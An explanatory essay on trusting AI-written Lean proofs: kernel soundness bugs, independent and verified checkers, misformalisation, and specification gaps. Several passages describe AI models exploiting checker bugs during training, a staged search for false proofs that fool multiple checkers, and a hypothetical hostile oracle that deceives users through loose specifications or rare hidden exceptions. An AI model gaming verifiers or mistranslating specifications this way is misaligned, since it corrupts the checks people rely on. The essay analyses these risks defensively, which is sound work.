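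An AI model may already have exploited flaws in Lean during training. Max, who works on cybersecurity and formal methods and co-wrote the post about Lean's soundness bugs under that name, writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI discovered all the faults it found by looking for them or came across some when a model in training exploited them. De Moura's account of a specialised cybersecurity system suggests that OpenAI searched deliberately for the first six. For the August faults, the release notes say only that OpenAI used internal models. The difference matters because a company that discovers a fault when a model exploits it in training has also been training that model to use it. Outsiders learned about DeepSeek's faulty proofs only because the company published them and a user happened to read them closely.

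Max has bet $256 against the other author, Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, that within a year of the post somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes the comparator. For Max to win, at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss the proof, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to expose. It could be a fault in Lean or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

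Max expects this because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and proof assistants are an attractive place to do reinforcement learning. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks the results will be easy to spot. To escape notice, a false proof has to look normal however people inspect it, and most don't. For example, the faulty definition in Kumar's disproof causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. People can also study the exported file that the comparator uses, without running any of the author's programs.

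Thomas's argument is more convincing for short proofs and startling claims, which attract attention from experts. But Thomas concedes that a small exploit inside a very large proof would be "a completely different story", because models can easily write 100 million lines of code. The bet also covers only proofs that experts stop to discuss, so it excludes false lemmas in routine engineering.

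## Do independent and verified checkers solve the problem?

An expert may never see a false lemma in routine engineering, so the checking software is often the only defence against it. Lean's developers encourage people to run several separately written checkers on the same proof, and since October 2026 they have also supplied checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness. Both measures greatly reduce the risk from programming mistakes, though users still have to take some things on trust.

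### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one ordinary proof in a million, and their errors are independent. Both will then wrongly accept one proof in a trillion. A community that checked a million proofs a day would expect this to happen about once every 2,700 years.

These odds don't apply to an author who is looking for a false proof that passes. That author will fail, however long the search lasts, unless there is a false proof that both programs accept. If there is one, its rarity among ordinary proofs gives little protection, because the author needs to find it only once.

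The author can also search in stages. With the same odds, about a million attempts should turn up a false proof that fools one checker. If the author can produce endless variations on that proof, and one in a million also fools the other checker, another million attempts should be enough. The total is then two million instead of a million million, and a third checker would add only a million more. Real faults aren't scattered at random, so a real search could be much easier than this, or impossible. Anyone can download the checkers, so the author can run them many times in private before publishing anything.

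A false proof can pass both programs even if their faults are unrelated, as they were in the Collatz "disproof". De Moura concludes that checking with a second program still works, because the disproof needed a fault in each, but that people who rely on it must keep both programs up to date. The public website for Lean's comparator now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track changes to nanoda daily.

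### Copied designs

When programmers copy part of one checker into another, they also copy any faults in that part. Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, is written in Lean but closely follows the official C++ kernel. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, warns that it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4Lean did have the kernel fault behind the Collatz disproof, because its code for complicated type definitions was ported from the kernel.

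Checkers written by different people can still have the same faults. In August 2026, one false proof passed both nanoda and the official kernel. Programmers who implement the same logic may well make mistakes in the same intricate places. According to Breitner, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that the developers use to test and compare checkers, contained 36 checkers by December. If many of them follow the same few designs, they offer less variety than 36 separate designs would.

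### Has a second checker ever caught anything?

Paulson wrote on 30 July 2026 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The checker nanoda had also accepted the Collatz disproof. In his comparison, a car breaks down from the strain of towing a spare, and the spare doesn't work either. He meant that the systems that store proofs are also the ones whose designers put too much into the kernel.

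Two days later de Moura reported the programming mistakes that OpenAI's system had found in the kernel, and added that nanoda had caught all of them.

This doesn't quite contradict Paulson, because nanoda didn't discover those faults. An AI system found them by examining the kernel, and nanoda turned out not to share them. But someone who receives a proof from a hostile author mainly wants to know whether a second checker would have blocked it, and nanoda would have blocked proofs that exploited at least three faults that threatened soundness. This record is no guarantee, since the fault later that month got past both programs.

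Paulson's observation about the past is also weaker evidence than it seems. Before 2026 hardly anyone was trying to get false proofs past a kernel, so second checkers had very little to catch.

### Proving a checker correct

Even if many checkers accept a proof, they might all share a fault. Ruling that out requires proving that a checker accepts only sound proofs. Carneiro regards such verification as one of three defences, alongside testing and independent reimplementation. He takes Lean 4's soundness bugs as a warning that developers can't avoid their predecessors' mistakes "through sheer force of will".

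Lean4Lean was the first attempt to verify a Lean checker. Carneiro wrote a formal definition of Lean's typing rules and proved that some representative functions in the checker obey them. This work was far from finished when it exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. The checker could already check all of Mathlib, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

The largest gap in the theory was in the complicated type definitions, where the Collatz fault lay. De Moura believes Carneiro would have found the fault while trying to finish that part, because the proof would have failed. In October he expected the verification to be finished within a few months. In early December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

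Because Lean4Lean resembles the official kernel, it is a poor independent check on the kernel but a very useful program to verify. If both use the same flawed method, trying to prove Lean4Lean correct should reveal the flaw.

### Breitner's first attempt

In the summer of 2026, Breitner, who works at Lean's developer, the Lean FRO, looked for a faster route. He doubted that the theory needed for a verified checker was ready, so he began with what he calls a "verifying" checker. A verified checker has one proof that covers everything it will ever accept, whereas a verifying checker justifies each step as it goes, in a simpler logic.

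On 30 July he asked Claude to build one from nanoda's code, using set theory as the simpler logic. If [e] is the set that represents a Lean expression e, the program had to do two things:

- Whenever it simplified e to e′, it had to prove that [e] = [e′].
- Whenever it decided that e had type t, it had to prove that [e] is a member of [t].

For example, when it simplified 2 + 2 to 4, it had to prove that both expressions stand for the same set.

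After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Writing and carrying around these small proofs took time, and so did repeated checks. Each time the program simplified a function applied to an input, it first had to establish separately that the function accepts that input, because this doesn't follow from the result belonging to the right set. Breitner calls this extra work a "certification tax".

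He abandoned the program but kept a by-product that he considers crucial to what followed, a tool that rebuilds any of Lean's complicated type definitions from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version obeys the right rules. This approach is close to Paulson's advice to keep such features out of the kernel. Breitner had never found the theory behind these definitions suspect and thought mistakes were more likely in the bookkeeping of the programs that implement it.

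### Con-leche and con-ron

Breitner went on to produce a verified checker called con-leche. De Moura describes it as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof "under heavy supervision" by Breitner.

"Consistent" here means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a way to interpret everything in the collection as sets so that all the theorems are true. The model follows Carneiro's earlier work, which interprets a false statement as the empty set. A proof that 0 equals 1 would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept one, even from a hostile author.

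The theorem rules out both programming mistakes in the checking code and a contradiction in the part of Lean's logic that con-leche accepts. It assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent.

Con-leche is fast despite being verified. On all of Mathlib, it runs 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds using eight parallel threads.

The theorem concerns con-leche's algorithm, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program behave differently from the algorithm Claude proved correct. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the same compiler or runtime bug exists in both languages.

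A user who runs both con-leche and con-ron is well protected against compiler faults. But con-ron adds no protection if the theorem about con-leche is flawed, because con-ron relies on the same theorem.

Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, goes further. Its developers proved that its machine code is correct, so users don't have to trust a compiler. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for soundness. But HOL Light uses a simpler logic than Lean, and Candle can't check Lean proofs directly.

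### When an AI proves the checker correct

Suppose the lying stranger offers a buyer a new calculator, along with a proof that it multiplies correctly. The buyer can accept it without trusting the stranger, provided they understand the statement being proved and can check the proof with another tool. For con-leche, that tool was the official Lean kernel, which developers had spent the summer repairing.

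The arrangement reduces what the official kernel has to get right, even though it looks circular. Someone who relies on con-leche needs the kernel to have been right about one public proof, whereas someone who relies on the kernel alone needs it to withstand every hostile proof that anyone may ever send. Sceptics can run nanoda on the public proof and search it for anything odd. An ordinary mistake by Claude would almost certainly have made the kernel reject the proof. To get a false proof through, Claude would have had to exploit a fault in the kernel while an expert on Lean supervised the work.

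Running con-leche on its own proof would add little. If con-leche were faulty, it might accept a faulty proof about itself.

The wording of the theorem needs more attention from people than the proof does. If the definition of a model were too loose, Claude could have proved a true but nearly worthless statement, and every kernel would rightly have accepted it. Someone who understands set theory has to read that definition and the statement that uses it, but not the rest.

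People also have to assume that the set theory is consistent. A consistent theory can still prove some false statements, but *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that consistency is enough for many claims about safety. Logicians call a claim Π₁ if it states that something holds in every case and a computer can check each case separately, such as "This program never opens the door without a password." If that claim were false, the program would open the door without a password in some run, and a theory with enough arithmetic could prove this from the steps of the run. If the theory also proved the original claim, it would be inconsistent. So when a consistent theory of this kind proves a Π₁ claim, the claim is true.

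### Five kernels in one command

Lean 4.35 made rechecking much easier. Its `lake check` command exports a project's proofs and runs the official kernel on them in a sandbox, separately from the rest of Lean. A stricter setting, `lake check --paranoid`, also runs nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron, which now come with Lean. De Moura asks users to tell the developers if the kernels disagree.

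A disagreement between checkers doesn't show which program is wrong, and a user who insists that every checker accept a proof will reject some valid ones. If each of five checkers wrongly rejected 1% of valid proofs, independently of the others, about 5% of valid proofs would fail at least one check. These rejections waste time but don't cause false results to be accepted.

The verified checkers also need upkeep. The Lean developers are simplifying the official kernel, and each change to its logic has to go into con-leche as well. Breitner then has to repair con-leche's proof. This work also protects the kernel, because he couldn't complete the proof if a change introduced a contradiction.

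### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how the checkers had fared by that evening:

| Checker | Result | Time or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
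| con-leche, latest version | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36 | Declined | Could not handle one type definition in the proof |
| Lean4Lean | Accepted | Five of the 175,187 files needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| Official kernel, on the compiled files | Accepted | |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | Can use only one thread |

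The older versions of the two verified checkers didn't support that kind of definition, so their refusals weren't evidence of an error in the proof. But the refusals show that a verified checker can be unable to check a proof when users most need it to. If no newer version had been available, people would have had to wait or rely on unverified programs.

A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers from outside groups had all accepted the exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. They pointed to the two verified checkers in particular to address fears that it might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic.

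Building a proof takes more computing time than checking it. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, needed 52 hours to compile Alpöge's library on a 20-core machine. Someone who only wants to check the result can download the exported file instead. They don't have to trust whoever made the file, because a damaged or altered copy can pass only if it still contains a valid proof.

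### Tens of millions of lines

Paulson's complaint about the size of stored proofs is more compelling for a proof this large. The exported Riemann proof takes up 62 gigabytes when unpacked, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it, which few laptops have.

De Moura mentions larger projects, including an existing proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If con-leche's needs grew in proportion to the number of lines, checking a billion lines on the same machine would take about three hours. But the exported file would fill 3.6 terabytes and the check would need about 3 terabytes of memory, so storage and memory would become obstacles well before time did.

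De Moura says the current way of using outside checkers won't cope with projects of that size. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact file format and on incremental checking, which would avoid rechecking parts that haven't changed. Incremental checking needs a record of which parts have already passed. A hostile author who could alter that record could get a bad proof accepted without fooling any kernel, so the record would have to become part of the trusted base.

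### Does this settle the wager?

Max bet Thomas that a flawed AI-written Lean proof will get past both the comparator and the experts. Thomas had hoped the question might never arise, because someone might finish a verified kernel, or there might be so many different kernels that no false proof could pass them all. Two verified kernels now come with Lean.

Max's doubts go beyond kernels. He has learned from his experience in cybersecurity that nobody can guarantee a system is secure, since attackers can exploit things its designers never modelled. Some attacks corrupt a computer's memory through the physics of its chips, and he can imagine an innocent-looking calculation doing the same. Con-leche's proof doesn't cover such attacks, because it assumes the hardware works. Running the check on several kinds of machine would help, and Thomas hopes the world's hardware is already varied enough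 to stop one attack from working everywhere.

Thomas relies more on inspection. The commands that let an author tamper with Lean's normal operation are distinctive, and he thinks experts could often find them with a text search. He also argues that Lean has a limited number of places to hide something.

They agree that AI models will try to cheat, but Breitner is less sure that they have started. He has seen publicity stunts made to look as if an AI agent was trying to exploit a bug in Lean, but he has not yet seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked. DeepSeek's prover did learn a shortcut that nobody had requested, but that shortcut never got a false proof past the kernel.

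Alpöge's proof met most of the wager's conditions: AI wrote it, experts discussed it and it passed the comparator. It doesn't win the bet for Max, because it is correct. But it shows that experts will run every checker they have, including the verified ones, within a day or two of a startling proof appearing. That makes a kernel fault a less promising way for Max to win. Under the terms, Max can also win with a proof whose formal statement is subtly wrong, and no checker, verified or not, tests whether a statement matches what its author meant to prove.

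## Can a correctly checked answer still mislead?

A correctly checked answer can still mislead. A sound checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people act on what they think the statement means. If the statement doesn't mean the same thing as the claim it is supposed to express, an error called misformalisation, a flawless proof can still leave the reader with a false belief. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, describes the match between the statement's meaning and the intended claim as the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee.

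### A false version of Fermat

Kevin Buzzard, who holds the grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives the example on the Xena blog of a two-line Lean definition named "FermatsLastTheorem". It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem that Wiles proved looks similar but requires a, b and c to be positive.

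Lean compiles this definition without an error because a definition can express a false statement. No sound checker would accept a proof of that statement. But if someone asked an oracle to prove or disprove it, the oracle could return a valid proof that it is false, and anyone who read only the name would think that Fermat's Last Theorem had been disproved.

A statement that is too weak is harder to notice, because its proof succeeds. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The proof added no axioms and passed all six kernel checks on the comparator's public website. Karazoupis then tested the pairs of primes that the proof supplied for 999,998 even numbers, and only one pair added up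 to the right total. The kernels had made no mistake, since the formal statement was true. The comparator couldn't detect the problem either, because it compares a solution with the user's challenge, and here the challenge was misleading.

### Papers whose code proves something else

Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one written by AI. The first is whether the formal statement matches the written one. Another is whether the code compiles, and checking this may take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

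Buzzard first says that around 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release have Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but later gives the number as 290, or 40%. In around 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. If 290 is right, about 250 papers, or 35% of the release, have code that at least states the main theorem.

One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper's Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive, but not the conjecture itself. A reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily trust a theorem that Lean never checked. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalisations were complete. He has no reason to think that the untested papers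 would fail his tests.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, dated 4 December, needs similar care. The conjecture is that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure, which is what allows people to do calculus on it. One exception is enough to disprove this, and Lean accepted a proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers also claim there are infinitely many exceptions, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

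### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

An expert can spot the mistake in the two-line version of Fermat at a glance, but other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Someone has submitted a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, to Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures. According to Xena, the statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, not counting any attempt at a proof.

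Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries. According to the theorem, each one either belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof in 2026. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

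A checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups is evidence that the definitions in the theorem are right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound checker would reject every proof of it. But some mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. If the definition of "simple group" left out the difficult cases, or one entry on the list matched every group, the proof would still succeed and the result would be worth much less. An author who wanted to mislead people would choose a mistake of this kind.

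Authors can at least show readers which Lean statements to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release from August 2026 that lists its twelve main results. For each result, the list gives the exact name of the Lean statement, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. A reader who wants to check the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The list also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI agents rather than people did the reviewing.

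### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

A written proof and a formal proof can also differ in their arguments, even when they reach the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a simple case. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof of this, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

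They make the same complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which Quanta Magazine attributes to a group of 10,000 AI agents working under the direction of the company's mathematicians. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues examine two places where the two differ:

- Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the solution of an equation, together with its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of the function on the equation's right-hand side. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Lean has therefore proved something weaker than the lemma.
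- A bound on the effect of pressure, numbered (10.19), appears in Lean in another form and with another proof. The Lean version also depends on how steeply the difference between two candidate flows varies from place to place. This makes the two bounds hard to compare, and neither simply replaces the other.

They asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about each passage, and it reported a mismatch after about three minutes. They also compared the texts themselves, a task they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

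None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. The weaker bound was evidently strong enough, because the formal proof reaches its conclusion. The mismatch matters to people who want to use the paper for something else. A mathematician who used Lemma 8.6 in a new problem would be relying on an estimate that those Lean theorems don't establish.

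It also matters to people who want to understand the result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the 166-page paper very hard to learn from. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the results himself. That is a little harsh on the formal theorem, since anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, but it fairly describes trusting an unchecked explanation because it came with a checked theorem. An oracle could supply a correct proof with a misleading explanation of why it works, and people would probably base their next decisions on the explanation.

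### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. Bastounis and colleagues prove that one kind of faithful translation is an even harder problem.

They imagine a textbook with an endless list of equations. Each equation contains a number n and at least nine other unknowns. For each one, the author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that

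(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

The algebra is trivial, but the remark depends on N existing. In the shorter equation x + y − n = 0, every n has a solution, because x can be n and y can be 0. So N doesn't exist, and r is undefined. A Lean version of the remark can compile anyway, because the library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, even though the r in the original remark doesn't exist.

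Suppose that a translator must always either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. It would have to decide, for every equation on the list, whether N exists. Even a device that solved the halting problem wouldn't be enough. For any single n, the device could determine whether a program searching for a solution would ever stop, and so whether there is one. But someone would still have to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if every n had a solution, this search would go on forever. The theorem also rules out any cleverer method. The authors construct families of texts that are even harder to translate, with no upper limit, by adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of N. This is what they mean when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

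The theorem covers a narrower task than that phrase suggests. It applies only to a translator that must give a verdict on every text in an infinite family and can't answer "I don't know". It doesn't establish whether a particular paper has a faithful translation, and a human translator following a fixed procedure would face the same limit. The requirement also seems too strict. A careful translator could write the hidden assumption into the formal statement, as "N exists, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". The translator can write this without knowing whether it is true, which leaves the hard question to whoever tries to prove it. So the theorem shows that no translator can always tell whether a text makes sense, but a translator may still be able to express what the text means. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the article.

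Experience with real books is a better reason for caution. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read some of it. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry, the system appeared to have proved exactly what Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else. Today's models are stronger and may well do better, but this code had passed both Lean and Meta's check for faithfulness, which relied mainly on other AI systems, before human readers found the errors.

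### A proof about a model of the world

Unlike a claim in mathematics, a claim about a machine has to be translated into mathematics before it can be proved, and the translation can leave out details. Suppose engineers prove that a lift's software never moves the lift while the doors are open. The software relies on a sensor to tell whether the doors are open, so the engineers have proved only that it never moves the lift while the sensor reads "open". If the sensor jams in the "closed" position, the lift can move with its doors open even though the theorem still holds.

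The property being proved may also be the wrong one. Someone could have proved that the British bank's cash machines, described earlier, never paid out unless the PIN a customer typed matched the one on the card. That proof wouldn't have stopped the thief, who changed only the account number.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised similar doubts in 1979, when they argued against the movement to verify programs formally, on the grounds that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 papers and call specification one of three fatal weaknesses in its approach. "Fatal" is too strong for mathematics, where experts can read a short formal statement and agree on what it means. The word is easier to defend for machines, because reading a specification cannot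 reveal that a sensor is about to jam.

Andrew Dickson made a similar case against provably safe AI in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols, so at best they could give guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI system behaves in the physical world, and only over short periods. He thought most of the threats people worry about are too complex to model.

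Defenders of such proposals accept that there is a gap but disagree about how much it matters. Dalrymple and colleagues propose stating the assumptions openly and building models that allow for a range of possibilities. The lift's designers, for example, could include a jammed sensor in the model, add a second sensor, and prove that the lift stays still unless both report closed doors. This would be an improvement, and a proof is a good way to confirm that it works. But the proof covers only the failures that somebody thought to include, so a power surge that damaged both sensors could still make the lift move with its doors open.

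Later developments partly support each side. AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing long proofs, so that labour is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, but this doesn't make the models behind the proofs more accurate. ARIA's proposed firewall would deal only with messages between computers. Engineers design computers to follow exact rules, so a formal model of a computer can be very close to the real thing, which is not true of human cells. The choice of a firewall suggests that Dickson's criticism is strongest for biology and human behaviour, and much weaker for software that deals only with other software.

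### Who writes the formal question?

Even careful experts can write a question that differs from the one they care about. The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official Navier–Stokes problem in 2000. It gives solvers several options, one of which allows an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof takes that option and uses a very contrived force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind a fluid with no such force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him that the Clay problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". On 17 September three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach, replies that every known fluid is under some kind of force, so including one makes sense.

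The question had been public for 26 years and carried a million-dollar prize. A system that searches for any valid answer is not directed toward the version of the question people meant, and the version they left open by accident may be easier to solve.

An oracle that helps to write the question could mislead more easily. Suppose a power company asks for a firewall that lets only authorised commands reach its substations, and the oracle turns this request into a formal specification. If the oracle's definition of "authorised" includes a command that the company would not allow, the oracle can supply a valid proof that the firewall meets the specification, and Lean's kernels will correctly accept it. The oracle could therefore deceive the company without finding a fault in a kernel.

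The oracle would have some influence even if it never mistranslated anything. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that ordinary language is ambiguous and that one sentence can have several faithful translations. In "Only staff may send commands", for example, "staff" might or might not include contractors. If the oracle chooses the reading, it can pick the one whose consequences it prefers, much as the newspaper's oracle could choose between forecasts that would each come true.

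People can prevent this by writing the formal question before the oracle is involved, as in Arbital's dialogue about the proof-only oracle. This is practical for famous problems. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute called for public challenge files that state open problems in advance, and warned that these could contain mistakes too. Elliot Glazer thought people had already scrutinised Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly, almost a year before the proof appeared. Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is much harder to deal with, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version means the same thing. Most questions for an oracle would be more like the lemma, since nobody would have formalised them before.

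If people do need help with the translation, they can make the result easier to inspect. The maintainers of the Lean formalisation leaderboard, a public benchmark for AI systems, review each new problem before adding it. They prefer statements that use mostly Mathlib's definitions, with perhaps a page of extra material, which an expert can read in an afternoon. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) describes a way to write specifications inside a proof assistant in something close to ordinary English. This method reduces the need to trust whoever does the formalising, but doesn't remove it.

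People can also test a statement before anyone proves it. Substituting zeros into the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem immediately exposes the mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* automates part of this with fuzz testing, in which a program tries large numbers of inputs. Such tests work well against careless translations but offer less protection against a hostile oracle, which could add an exception so rare that random inputs would almost never reach it. A second AI system might find the exception by reading the definitions, as GPT-6 Astra Ultra found the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. But an AI review can also miss a lot, as happened with Meta's textbooks.

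Two engineers could also formalise the request separately and without the oracle's help, then ask the oracle to prove that their versions are equivalent. The kernels can check that proof, so the engineers don't have to trust the oracle for it. If the versions differ, the engineers can ask for a command that one version allows and the other blocks, and decide for themselves whether the firewall should allow it. If the versions are equivalent, neither engineer has made a slip that the other avoided, but both may have forgotten the same command.
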